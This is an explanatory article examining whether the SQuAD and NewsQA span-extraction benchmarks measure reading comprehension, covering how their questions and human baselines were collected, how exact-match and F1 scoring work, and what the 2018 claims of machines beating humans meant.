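# Do span-extraction benchmarks such as SQuAD and NewsQA measure reading comprehension?

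## What is span extraction, and why was it said to be a poor test of comprehension?

In research on language technology, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given passage. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of passages, questions and answers with an agreed way of marking. Reading benchmarks differ in what counts as an answer. In a cloze test, the system fills in a word deleted from a sentence, and in a multiple-choice test, it picks from a list of options. In span extraction, it selects a span, which is an unbroken stretch of words in the passage.

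Two of the best-known span-extraction benchmarks, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) and NewsQA, date from 2016. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning built on fables, still lists both among the notable datasets of their kind. But less than a year after SQuAD came out, a group at Carnegie Mellon University suggested that span extraction might be a poor test of comprehension, because people did not score very well at it.

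*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the format with a short passage on precipitation. Its first sentence defines precipitation as a product of condensed water vapor "that falls under gravity". One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the right part of the passage and then work out that "under" indicates a cause, not a location. Another question asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer is "within a cloud".

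The questions come without a list of options, so every span in the passage is a candidate answer. A passage of M words contains M(M + 1)/2 spans, which is 5,050 for a passage of 100 words. Most of these are absurd answers, but some differ from the right one by only a word or two, and choosing between these affects the scores.

### What the designers wanted

Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted a dataset that was both large and realistic, which was hard to find in 2016. People wrote the questions for MCTest, a set of children's stories with multiple-choice questions, but there were only 2,640, too few to train the statistical models of the time. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset had about 1.4 million questions, but software had produced them by blanking out names in news summaries.

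Span extraction let researchers collect real questions in bulk while keeping the marking manageable. A free-form answer, written in the answerer's own words, can be right in many ways, and a program has trouble telling which answers are right. If every answer has to come from the passage, a program can compare it with the words that a person highlighted. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave this ease of evaluation as a benefit of the format. They conceded that the format might rule out the highly interpretative questions found in standardized tests, but they still considered the answers they collected diverse, because these included dates, names, common noun phrases and whole clauses.

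Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), at the Maluuba research lab in Montréal, shared these aims in *NewsQA* and added another. They wanted questions that reflect curiosity, the kind people ask when they do not yet know what an article contains. They also wanted some questions that the article does not answer, since they reasoned that a competent reader should notice when the information is missing. Microsoft describes the dataset's purpose, on its page *NewsQA Dataset*, as helping researchers build algorithms for questions that require "human-level comprehension and reasoning skills".

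### How the two teams collected questions and answers

For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues started from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a link-based measure of importance. They drew 536 articles at random, removed images, figures and tables, and kept 23,215 paragraphs. Their paper gives a minimum paragraph length of 500 characters. Miller, Krauth and colleagues later rebuilt the collection process to make new test sets. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), they noted that the SQuAD team adopted the length rule only midway, so the dataset includes some shorter paragraphs.

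The team recruited crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the questions. Workers saw one paragraph at a time and had about four minutes to write up to five questions about it, at a rate of $9 an hour. For each question, they highlighted the smallest part of the paragraph that answered it. The team encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words. To discourage borrowing from the text, it put a reminder above every paragraph and disabled copy and paste. The workers produced 107,785 pairs of questions and answers.

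Four fifths of the articles went into a training set. The rest were split equally between a development set, for checking systems while building them, and a test set, for the final score. For each question in these two smaller sets, the team collected at least two more answers from other workers. It showed these workers the paragraph and the questions but not the original answers, and asked them to select the shortest span that answered each question. They could leave a question blank if no span answered it, and the suggested pace was five questions in two minutes. Each question in the development and test sets therefore has several reference answers, which are the human answers against which the program scores all others.

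NewsQA has 119,633 questions on 12,744 news articles from CNN. Trischler and colleagues split the work among three separate groups of crowdworkers:

1. Questioners saw only an article's headline and its summary points, and wrote up to three questions. The team rejected questions that shared too many words with the summary.
2. Answerers saw a question and the full article, and highlighted the answer. They could also reject the question as nonsensical, or choose a "null" answer if the article did not contain enough information. Each question went to 2.73 answerers on average.
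3. Validators saw the article, the question and the different answers that the second group had given. They chose the best one or rejected them all. The team used this stage for the 43.2% of questions on which no two answerers had agreed.

By the end, at least two workers had agreed on a span for 86.0% of the questions. For another 9.5% they agreed that the article did not contain an answer, and for 4.5% they still disagreed.

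In 5.68% of cases, the workers highlighted several separate spans, often because the answer was a list. Where two spans lay fewer than three words apart, the team joined them into one, including the words between. This workaround handled most of the cases, but the need for it shows that some answers don't fit well into a single unbroken stretch of text.

SQuAD's question writers were looking at the paragraph and, in most cases, already had a particular span in mind. NewsQA's question writers had never seen the article, so they had no intended span, and the answerers had to decide which words best met a request that might fit the text only loosely. The answerers also had more text to search. In the 2017 version of the paper by Trischler, Wang and colleagues, the average NewsQA article has 30.7 sentences, compared with 4.9 for the average SQuAD paragraph.

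### Exact match and F1

Both benchmarks use the same two scores, which compare an answer with a reference answer after minor cleaning of the text. Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that the scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The official scoring program (Hugging Face hosts a copy) also converts text to lower case and removes extra spaces.

Exact match, or EM, is the stricter score. After cleaning, an answer gets 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The EM for a whole benchmark is the percentage of questions that get a 1.

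F1 gives partial credit. The program treats the answer and the reference answer as two bags of words, paying no attention to word order, and counts the words that they share. A word that appears twice in both counts twice. From that count it computes:

- precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

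Precision falls when an answer includes words that the reference answer lacks, and recall falls when an answer leaves out words that the reference answer includes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would be. If an answer shares no words with the reference answer, F1 is 0.

Rajpurkar and colleagues give an example in which two of their workers answered the same question differently, one with "monsoon trough" and the other with "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer answer is the reference, it has four words after cleaning removes "the": "movement", "of", "monsoon" and "trough". Both words of the shorter answer appear in the reference, so precision is 2/2, or 1, and recall is 2/4, or 0.5. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. EM is 0 because the two strings are not identical. Swapping the roles of the two answers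 exchanges precision and recall but doesn't change F1 or EM.

The scores of short answers are sensitive to very small differences in wording. Trischler and colleagues gave the example of "1996" and "in 1996", which are equally correct answers to a question about a date. If "in 1996" is the reference answer, "1996" gets an EM of 0. They put its F1 at 0.5, but the formula gives 0.67, since precision is 1 and recall is 0.5.

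These are boundary disagreements, in which two answers pick out the same fact but start or end at different words. The benchmarks partly allow for them. When a question has several reference answers, the program compares an answer with each one and keeps the best score. It then averages these best scores over all questions to get the final F1. If a third worker had also highlighted "monsoon trough", the short answer would have matched a reference answer and scored 1 on both measures. A score on these benchmarks therefore depends partly on how many reference answers the team collected.

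The systems of 2016 and 2017 are now obsolete, but their scoring rules are still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly released language models, includes SQuAD among its tests. The model writes out an answer instead of pointing to a place in the passage, and the answer is scored by F1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 93.5, and 96.9 on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that exact match and F1 remain the usual measures for span extraction, but that neither agrees closely with human judgments of whether an answer is right.

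### The objection from the authors of RACE

In April 2017 Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, presented a rival dataset of multiple-choice questions taken from English examinations in Chinese schools. Part of their case for it was a criticism of existing datasets. A short paragraph of the paper deals with benchmarks that take spans as answers, among which they counted SQuAD, NewsQA and two others, MS MARCO and TriviaQA. They granted that such benchmarks are challenging, because the number of possible spans is usually large. Then they made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

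1. Restricting answers to spans of the passage may be unrealistic.
2. More importantly, the restriction may not be intuitive even for people.
3. The scores that people get are a sign of this. They reach only 80.3% on SQuAD (or 65%, by Trischler and colleagues' measurement) and 46.5% on NewsQA.
4. The aim of machine reading is to approach human comprehension. A format that people find unnatural may therefore not be "a good examination" of it.

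Lai and colleagues' argument is very brief, and they hedged it with "may" throughout, so it would be unfair to read it as a claim of proof. The paper offers no evidence for the first step, and the human scores bear only on the second. A format could be unrealistic but give people no trouble, or be awkward for people but close to a task they need machines to do.

The first step was in dispute at the time. Earlier that month, Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, had called the span setting "quite natural". He was thinking of search engines. Software can often find a document that contains what the user wants, he wrote, and the remaining task is to pick out the shortest piece of text that answers the question. Lai and colleagues were thinking of school exams, where a teacher wants to know whether a student has understood the text. The two sides judged realism against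 different activities, and both could be right.

The argument is missing a premise between its third and fourth steps. Low human scores count against a comprehension test only if people who understand the passage should score high on it. That seems reasonable, and Lai and colleagues probably took it as obvious. But the argument then also depends on the test-takers having understood what they read and lost marks anyway, which the scores alone do not show.

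The three percentages that Lai and colleagues quoted also need careful reading, because all of them are exact match scores, the stricter of the two SQuAD measures. Earlier in the same paragraph, they had written that researchers cannot use plain accuracy on span benchmarks and need F1, BLEU or ROUGE instead. (BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer.) Trischler and colleagues had printed the F1 scores beside the exact match scores.

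| Human score | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, as measured by Rajpurkar and colleagues | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| SQuAD, as measured by Trischler and colleagues | 65.0% | 80.7% |
| NewsQA, as measured by Trischler and colleagues | 46.5% | 69.4% |

Human performance looks much better by F1 than by exact match, especially on NewsQA, where the gap is almost 23 points. This difference alone doesn't settle whether the benchmarks measure comprehension. An F1 of 69.4% is still low for people reading news stories in their own language, and sharing words with the correct answer, which earns partial credit, doesn't necessarily show partial understanding.

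Lai and colleagues also wrote that when the candidate answers come straight from the passage, a system can solve many questions by searching for matching words, without deeper reasoning, and that this restriction limits the types of question that can be asked. They added that questions written by crowdworkers or generated by software bring noise into a dataset. If these complaints hold, a span benchmark could be a poor test of comprehension even if people scored 100% on it.

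The argument depends first on where the human scores came from. Two teams tested people on SQuAD and got exact match scores more than 15 points apart, so the scores must reflect something about the measurement as well as the format. The argument also depends on why answers lost marks. If people misread the passage, the benchmark may simply be hard. If most of the lost marks come from boundary disagreements like the one over the monsoon trough, the problem is the marking, and better marking might fix it. The complaints about word matching and question types need different evidence, about how well systems can score without comprehension and what no span can express. Even a poor test is worth using if the alternatives are worse, so multiple-choice and free-form answers need the same scrutiny.

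## How were the human scores on SQuAD and NewsQA obtained, and why do they differ?

A human score is the score people get when a program grades their answers the same way it grades a system's. Researchers must choose who answers, what instructions to give them, whether to use one person's answer or a vote, and how many reference answers to compare it with. The human tests on SQuAD and NewsQA differed in these choices, and scores on SQuAD's development set alone range from 80.7% to 95.1% F1.

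### One worker graded against the others

Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the human scores for SQuAD 1.0, the first release, from answers they had already collected rather than from a separate test. They had at least three answers for each question in the development and test sets. They scored the second answer as if a system had produced it, using the others as reference answers. This gave an EM of 80.3% and an F1 of 90.5% on the development set, and 77.0% and 86.8% on the test set.

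Rajpurkar and colleagues described this human performance as "based on interannotator agreement". The program measured how well the second worker's answer matched the words that at least two other people had highlighted, and nobody checked whether the answer was right. The workers who supplied the extra answers were also in a hurry, since the suggested pace allowed 24 seconds per question. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of them found no answer in the paragraph and left a blank. The paper does not say how the blanks were graded, but counting them as wrong would have lowered the human score by at most 2.6 points.

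The method also puts people at a small disadvantage to systems. A system's answer has at least three reference answers to match, but a worker's answer has one fewer because it can't serve as its own reference. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of claims that machines outperform people at language tasks, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) also objected to the choice of worker, arguing that grading an arbitrary annotator against two others probably underestimates people.

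d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues (2020), in *FQuAD*, a French dataset modeled on SQuAD, made the choice less arbitrary. They collected three answers per question, let each one in turn play the part of the system's answer, and averaged the three results. This takes out the luck of the draw, but it still grades one person at a time against two others.

The next release, SQuAD 1.1, has human scores of 82.3% EM and 91.2% F1 on the test set, 5.3 and 4.4 points higher than in SQuAD 1.0. Neither *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which reported the new scores, nor d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues, who repeated them, explained the rise. The French team also gave human scores for the SQuAD 1.1 development set without a source. These scores, 80.5% EM and 91% F1, are almost the same as in SQuAD 1.0. A new grading rule would probably have changed the scores on both sets,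 so the most likely cause is a correction to the test questions or their reference answers, though no source confirms this.

### A vote among about five people

SQuAD 2.0 mixes the old questions with new ones that the paragraph does not answer, so that systems have to recognize when no answer exists. To measure human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired new crowdworkers, who either highlighted an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. The researchers suggested that workers spend a minute per question and paid them $10.50 an hour, compared with 24 seconds and $9 an hour for the extra answers in SQuAD 1.0.

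They collected 4.8 answers per question on average and took a majority vote. In a tie, an answer beat an abstention and a shorter answer beat a longer one. The winning answers scored 86.3% EM and 89.0% F1 on the development set, and 86.9% and 89.5% on the test set. The vote was there to reduce noise from individual workers. SQuAD 1.1 had no such protection, and the three authors noted that its single-person score therefore probably underestimates people. (The 4.8 answers went into the vote. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues took the number to be the average count of reference answers in both SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, which looks like a misreading.)

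Human EM on the test set is 4.6 points higher in SQuAD 2.0 than in SQuAD 1.1, but human F1 is 1.7 points lower. The unanswerable questions, which make up 4,332 of the 8,862 in the SQuAD 2.0 test set, help to explain this. On these questions, abstaining earns full marks on both measures and any other response earns nothing, so there are no answer boundaries to disagree about and no partial credit. A system that always abstains therefore gets an F1 of 48.9%.

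The 2.6-point gap between human EM and F1 on SQuAD 2.0 must therefore come entirely from the answerable half, where it is about 5 points, compared with 8.9 on SQuAD 1.1. A vote that removes unusual boundaries would narrow the gap. But the workers also had more time, and the SQuAD 2.0 test set draws on only 28 of the 46 articles in the earlier one, so the vote may not explain the whole reduction.

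Some questions are also wrongly labelled unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions with this label from the development set and found that 7 did have an answer in the paragraph. A reader who gives that answer scores zero on the question. If the sample is typical, this affects about 3.5% of all the questions in the development set.

### Outsiders take the test

In the December 2016 draft of their NewsQA paper, Trischler and colleagues report testing two near-native English speakers on 100 questions each from the NewsQA development set. The speakers scored 55.0% EM and 74.9% F1, and the team thought the F1 score was probably a ceiling for machines. The same two people scored 70.5% EM and 82.0% F1 on SQuAD.

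For the final version, published in August 2017, Trischler and colleagues used four English speakers and 1,000 questions from each dataset. The scores fell to 46.5% EM and 69.4% F1 on NewsQA, and to 65.0% and 80.7% on SQuAD. The NewsQA questions all had an answer that crowdworkers had agreed on or validators had chosen. Trischler and colleagues describe the draft's two testers as students, but withhold personal details about the four in the final version. Neither version describes the instructions, a time limit or any practice.

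Miller and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers made a compelling baseline, because the workers received no feedback and did not know how much detail SQuAD answers usually include. So the graduate students and postdocs on the team took the test themselves. Each first practiced on 500 questions from the training set, checking their answers against the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the SQuAD 1.1 development set, using the same interface as the crowdworkers, and averaged 95.1% F1.

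| Questions | Whose answers | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.0, development set | One crowdworker against at least two others | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| SQuAD 1.0, test set | One crowdworker against at least two others | 77.0% | 86.8% |
| SQuAD 1.1, development set | Method not stated; reported by d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues | 80.5% | 91% |
| SQuAD 1.1, test set | A single person; reason for the rise not stated | 82.3% | 91.2% |
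| SQuAD 2.0, development set | Majority vote of 4.8 crowdworkers on average; half the questions unanswerable | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0, test set | Majority vote of 4.8 crowdworkers on average; half the questions unanswerable | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| SQuAD, development set | NewsQA team's draft: two near-native speakers | 70.5% | 82.0% |
| SQuAD, development set | NewsQA team's final version: four English speakers, 1,000 questions | 65.0% | 80.7% |
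| SQuAD 1.1, development set | Researchers with 500 practice questions, about 1,000 questions | – | 95.1% |
| NewsQA, development set | Draft: two near-native speakers, 100 questions each | 55.0% | 74.9% |
| NewsQA, development set | Final version: four English speakers, 1,000 questions in total | 46.5% | 69.4% |

### The shrinking gap on NewsQA

Each version of the NewsQA paper offered the gap between people and machines as evidence that the dataset was hard. The size of the gap almost halved within a year. In F1 points, the three reported figures were:

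- December 2016 draft: 74.9 (people) − 49.6 (BARB, the team's own model) = 25.3
- A revision in between: 69.4 (people) − 49.6 (BARB) = 19.8
- August 2017 version: 69.4 (people) − 56.1 (FastQA, a model by another group) = 13.3

The gap between human and model scores shrank by 12.0 points, but 5.5 of those points came from new testers scoring lower than the old ones. The other 6.5 came from a better model. A reader who saw only the first and last figures for the gap could easily have credited all 12 points to progress in machine reading.

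The choice of human score mattered even more on SQuAD, where it determined whether FastQA looked close to human level in 2017 or far below it. Trischler and colleagues measured human performance themselves and reported that FastQA was 1.8 F1 points behind. That gap compares a human score from the development set with a model score from the test set. With both scores from the development set, the gap is 2.2 points against their human score and 12.0 against the original crowdworkers' 90.5%.

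### Why did people score 80.3% in one test and 65.0% in another?

Both of these EM scores come from the SQuAD development set, and chance cannot account for the difference. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the lower score is about 3 points either way, if each question counts as an independent trial. (Chance is a better explanation for the changes between the NewsQA team's own two rounds. With only 200 answers, the margin on the draft's 55.0% for NewsQA is about 7 points.)

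The number of reference answers may have differed. The original score compares each answer with at least two others. Trischler and colleagues say they measured their testers against "the second group of crowdsourced responses", which could mean all the extra answers the SQuAD team had collected or only the second answer listed for each question. Which they meant is unclear from the draft, because they describe the comparison as following the SQuAD team's procedure but elsewhere attribute the 82.0% to "a different methodology".

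The instructions probably differed too. The SQuAD team had asked for the shortest span, so both the answer it graded and the reference answers followed the same rule. The NewsQA team asked its crowdworkers for a single continuous span. If the testers answered SQuAD questions the way they would answer NewsQA questions, they would have included words that the SQuAD team had asked its workers to leave out. There is a hint of this in the two teams' breakdowns of answer types. NewsQA's has a separate category for prepositional phrases such as "in the attack", with 3.8% of the answers, while SQuAD's does not.

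The people tested also differed, since the original score compares crowdworkers with other crowdworkers, while the NewsQA team's testers were outsiders. Miller and colleagues were outsiders too, but their F1 was 14.4 points higher than those testers' on questions from the same set. The most obvious difference is that Miller and colleagues practiced with feedback, although as academics running the study they may also have been unusually careful. Their answers may also have been compared with an extra reference answer, since nobody had to remove one from the list to serve as the human answer.

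Low pay may also have held down the human scores on SQuAD, as Declerck and colleagues suggested. The crowdworkers who produced some of the other human scores they reviewed earned $23.75 an hour.

### A model case: "1996" and "in 1996"

The number of reference answers can by itself affect the human score. Suppose a question asks for a year and everyone who reads the passage understands it perfectly, but half of them highlight "1996" and the other half highlight "in 1996".

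With one reference answer, a reader's answer matches it half the time, so the expected EM is 50%. When the answers differ, their F1 is 2/3, so the expected F1 is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 83%.

With two reference answers, the reader's answer fails to match only if both references use the other form. The probability of that is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the expected EM rises to 75%. With n references, the expected EM is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ and the expected F1 is 1 − 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ.

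| Reference answers | Expected EM | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 75% | 92% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 96% |

All the answers in this example are correct, yet EM varies by 37.5 points. Expected EM is even lower when more answers are acceptable. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues gave a French question about Napoleon's coronation for which they would accept "mai 1804", "en mai 1804" or "1804". If readers were equally likely to choose each of three such forms, the expected EM would be 33% with one reference, 56% with two and 70% with three.

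The same example shows what a vote or practice can add. Suppose now that 80% of readers prefer "1996" and that there are two references. A single reader has an expected EM of 84%. A majority of five readers will settle on "1996" 94% of the time, which lifts the expected EM to about 93%. A reader who has learned from practice questions always to leave out the preposition gets 96%. Neither the vote nor the practice has improved anyone's understanding of the passage. (If readers split evenly between the two forms, a vote doesn't help at all, because it is as likely to pick one as the other.)

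The number of references is therefore a possible cause of the low scores. This example doesn't measure how much of the 15-point difference on SQuAD it explains, but comparing EM with F1 suggests that it can't explain all of it. In the even split, adding a second reference raises EM by 25 points but F1 by only about 8, a third as much. The NewsQA team's testers scored 15.3 points lower than the original crowdworkers on EM and 9.8 lower on F1, nearly two thirds as much. Stray prepositions lower F1 too little to produce that pattern. Many of the extra lost marks must have come from answers that shared fewer words with the references, either because the testers chose much longer or shorter spans or because they picked out something else.

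### Why did the same people score lower on NewsQA?

The four testers in the final NewsQA paper scored 18.5 points lower in EM on NewsQA than on SQuAD, and 11.3 points lower in F1. Because the same people took both tests, the cause must lie in the questions, the texts or the reference answers. Trischler and colleagues also found a gap in BLEU (56.0 on NewsQA and 62.5 on SQuAD) and in CIDEr (3.596 and 3.998), a word-sequence score designed to track human judgments of similarity more closely.

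Longer answers are one likely reason for the low EM. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues found that human EM falls quickly as answers get longer, on both SQuAD and their French dataset, FQuAD, while F1 changes much less. Human F1 is 91.2% on the test sets of both FQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 1.1, but human EM is 75.9% on FQuAD and 82.3% on SQuAD. Excluding articles, answers average 4.24 words in FQuAD and 2.72 in SQuAD. Clauses, which tend to be long, make up 18.3% of the answers in NewsQA and 3.7% in SQuAD.

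The mix of answer types explains less of NewsQA's low human F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported human F1 on SQuAD by answer type, and it ranged from 95.4% for names of people to 82.4% for verb phrases, with clauses at 84.5%. Weighting these scores by NewsQA's proportions lowers the overall F1 only from 90.5% to about 89.5%. That accounts for about one point of the 11.3-point gap, assuming that clauses are no harder to mark out in a news story than in an encyclopedia.

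Doubtful reference answers do not seem to be the main cause either. The NewsQA team compared its testers' scores with and without the answers that had needed validation, and found a difference of only 1.4 F1 points. This result deserves some caution because the same figure appears in the 2016 draft, which used different testers and far fewer questions.

News writing does not seem to explain the difference in human scores. One of Miller and colleagues' new test sets uses *New York Times* passages about as long as SQuAD's, and when they answered its questions themselves, their F1 was only 0.1 points lower than on the original SQuAD questions. But the datasets differ in several other ways. A NewsQA article is about six times as long as a SQuAD paragraph, and the people who wrote the questions had not read it. By the NewsQA team's count, 33.9% of NewsQA questions require inference or combining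 several sentences, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD. The number of reference answers may also differ, since the team does not report how many it used for NewsQA. Miller and colleagues cited the human scores on these two datasets as an example of a comparison that is hard to interpret because so many things change at once.

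## What do the low human scores show, and what did it mean when machines passed them?

Lai and colleagues took the low human scores as a sign that span extraction is a poor test of comprehension. Nine months later, two companies' systems narrowly beat the human EM on SQuAD, and journalists announced that computers could now read better than people. These conclusions conflict. If people understood the passages and lost marks anyway, the test is flawed and beating them on it means little. Beating them would be impressive if they lost marks because they misread, since the test may then be sound.

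### Why the dataset authors thought people lost marks

Both teams attributed the low human scores to disagreements about where an answer starts and ends. Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that mismatches on SQuAD came mostly from whether people included non-essential phrases, as with "movement of the monsoon trough", and not from "fundamental disagreements about the answer". Trischler and colleagues explained the low human EM on NewsQA similarly, writing that a complex dataset offers several ways to select equivalent answers. They concluded that simple automatic scores were inadequate for such a task, so they also reported BLEU and CIDEr.

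Neither team counted the mismatches by cause, so "mostly" has to be tested against other numbers. The NewsQA team gave "1996" against "in 1996" as an example, with an F1 of 0.5. The correct value is 0.67, and the error makes their explanation look better than it is. Their testers failed to match a reference answer exactly on 53.5% of the NewsQA questions. If each of those answers had earned 0.5, the overall F1 would have been 46.5 + 53.5 × 0.5, or about 73%, not far above the actual 69.4%. With the correct value of 0.67, it would have been 82%, almost 13 points too high. Differences larger than an extra preposition must therefore have lowered the testers' scores.

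The same arithmetic works for any pair of EM and F1 scores. An exact match earns full marks on both measures, so the gap between the overall scores is the partial credit for inexact answers. The average F1 of those answers is therefore (F1 − EM) ÷ (100 − EM). The overall F1 also limits how many answers can share no words with any reference answer, since each of these scores zero.

| People tested | Answers that were not exact matches | Average F1 of those answers | Most that can have shared no words |
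|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.0 development set, crowdworkers | 19.7% | 0.52 | 9.5% |
| SQuAD development set, NewsQA team's testers | 35.0% | 0.45 | 19.3% |
| NewsQA development set, the same testers | 53.5% | 0.43 | 30.6% |

An average of 0.43 could mean that nearly all the inexact answers overlapped moderately with a reference answer. It could also mean that about two thirds of them differed as little as "1996" and "in 1996", while the other third had no words in common with a reference answer. In the second case, the testers' answers would have had no overlap on about 19% of all the NewsQA questions. The same assumption gives about 4% for the crowdworkers on SQuAD. We can't tell from the totals which case is closer to the truth, but they allow for much more real disagreement on NewsQA than on SQuAD.

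Even an F1 score of 0 does not prove that someone misread the passage. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, gives an example from SQuAD in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker highlighted "Edinburgh" and two others highlighted "Scottish Parliament building". Both answers fit the question, but they share no words, so their F1 against each other is 0. Full Fact blamed the question for being poorly defined. Rajpurkar and colleagues graded only the second answer on each list, so whether this case lowered the human score depends on the order of the answers.

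### Did people understand the passages?

Human F1 on SQuAD varied with the type of answer, roughly as we would expect if people lost points by disagreeing about where an answer starts and ends. It was highest for names, dates and numbers, which usually have obvious boundaries, and lowest for verb phrases and clauses, where a reader has more choice about what to include.

That pattern is suggestive, but another possible explanation is that questions answered by a verb phrase or a clause are harder to understand than questions that ask for a name. The simple statistical baseline that Rajpurkar and colleagues built also did badly on such answers. It scored 72.1% F1 on dates and 31.2% on verb phrases, a much wider spread than in the human scores.

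A second breakdown in the same paper separates the two explanations better. The team measured how much each question's grammar differed from that of the sentence containing the answer. They took the chain of grammatical links between the question word and a word that appeared in both sentences, found the matching chain in the answer sentence, and counted the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. A reader who depends on surface resemblance should do worse as this count rises. The model did, but human scores stayed level. If the crowdworkers had been losing many marks because they couldn't follow the text, their scores should have fallen on the questions whose grammar differed most from the answer sentence. This is the best evidence in the SQuAD paper that they understood what they read, though it covers only one kind of difficulty.

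Bad questions explain some of the lost marks, but not most of them. Trischler and colleagues labeled 1,000 questions from each dataset by hand and found that 5.4% of the SQuAD questions and 6.4% of the NewsQA questions had no answer or no unique answer. One NewsQA question is about whose mother is moving to the White House. According to the article, Barack Obama's mother-in-law is moving there, but Michelle Obama is never mentioned, so a reader who understands the article still has no correct answer to highlight.

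Estimates of how many questions are ambiguous vary with the judge. Rajpurkar and colleagues put the share in SQuAD at 6.1%, counting questions where they disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer. Miller and colleagues used the same categories on a fresh sample of the same size, 192 questions, and found 1.6%, or 3 questions instead of about 12. Even the highest estimate is too low to explain the NewsQA scores. If every ambiguous question in NewsQA had earned an F1 of 0, that would account for only 6.4 of the 30.6 points that people lost. The two datasets also differ by only one point in ambiguity, while the same testers' EM differed by 18.5 points between them.

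The strongest sign of trouble in NewsQA is that no two answerers agreed at first on 43.2% of the questions. The human EM of 46.5%, however, comes from a test that used only questions for which at least two workers had eventually supported the same answer. Because the test left out the worst cases, the two figures together don't show that readers could not agree on what the answers were.

The human test included some questions on which answerers had at first disagreed. Answerers agreed at the first attempt on at most 56.8% of all questions, and 86.0% ended up with an agreed span, so at least a third of the questions eligible for the test must have gone through validation. If doubts about boundaries were pulling the scores down, testers should have done clearly worse on these questions. Trischler and colleagues found a difference of only 1.4 F1 points, which suggests instead that testers lost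 marks for some reason that applied to validated and unvalidated questions alike, such as a habit of highlighting more or fewer words than the crowdworkers did.

On SQuAD, most people probably found the answer and some marked its start or end differently, as the authors suggested. That explanation is much less certain for NewsQA. Many of the testers' answers may have been reasonable, but trivial differences in wording can't easily explain their low F1, and nobody reported reading through the mismatches to find out.

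### The best reply for the authors of RACE

Lai and colleagues could accept all this and still object to the format. If careful readers cannot tell where an answer should end, a test that marks them on it partly measures whether they know conventions unrelated to understanding the passage, such as the convention in SQuAD of answering "1996" rather than "in 1996".

There is good evidence for such a convention. Grammar often doesn't determine where a SQuAD answer should end. Rajpurkar and colleagues ran a parser, a program that divides sentences into grammatical phrases, over the development set. It identified only 77.3% of the correct answers as complete phrases, even ignoring punctuation and articles. Some of the rest will be parser errors, but a reader who always highlighted a complete phrase would still miss a fair number of reference answers by a word or two.

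A stranger result is that BARB, the NewsQA team's own model, scored higher than people on SQuAD questions that the team had labeled as ambiguous or lacking enough information. A likely reason is that BARB had trained on thousands of SQuAD answers and learned what crowdworkers tend to highlight. A better grasp of the passage is unlikely to explain the result, because these questions had no single right answer.

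Miller and colleagues' results point to the same conclusion. After practicing on 500 questions, these graduate students and postdocs reached 95.1% F1, 4.6 points above the original crowdworkers. The practice could have taught them how much detail a SQuAD answer includes, but not how to read English. Part of their lead may come from extra care, so it is only a rough guide to how much knowing the convention raises scores.

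The RACE paper was therefore right that human scores on span benchmarks reflect something besides comprehension. But its claim that the format is unnatural for people seems too strong, because the practiced readers lost only about five points in F1. The format has conventions that people can learn, as school examinations do. A pupil who doesn't know how much to write can lose marks on a text that he or she understood. The low scores are a good reason to distrust comparisons between people who have not learned the conventions and systems that have, but a weaker reason to think that the questions fail to test reading.

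### January 2018

Such a comparison made the news in January 2018. On the SQuAD 1.1 test set, a system from Microsoft had an exact-match (EM) score of 82.650% and one from Alibaba had 82.440%, both above the human score of 82.304%.

Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a report from Bloomberg, said that Alibaba had asked its model for exact answers to more than 100,000 questions. That is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training data. The test set has 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead of 0.136 points amounts to 13 questions and Microsoft's lead to 33. On a test this size, the margin of error on an EM of 82% is about 0.8 points either way, so a different set of questions could easily have put the people ahead.

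The companies called the result a milestone, though at least one described it more narrowly than the headline did. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, told reporters that machines could now answer "objective questions such as 'what causes rain'" with high accuracy, according to Valley News. O'Brien (2018), in *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*, also reported the cautious view that computers were still far from reading general text as people do.

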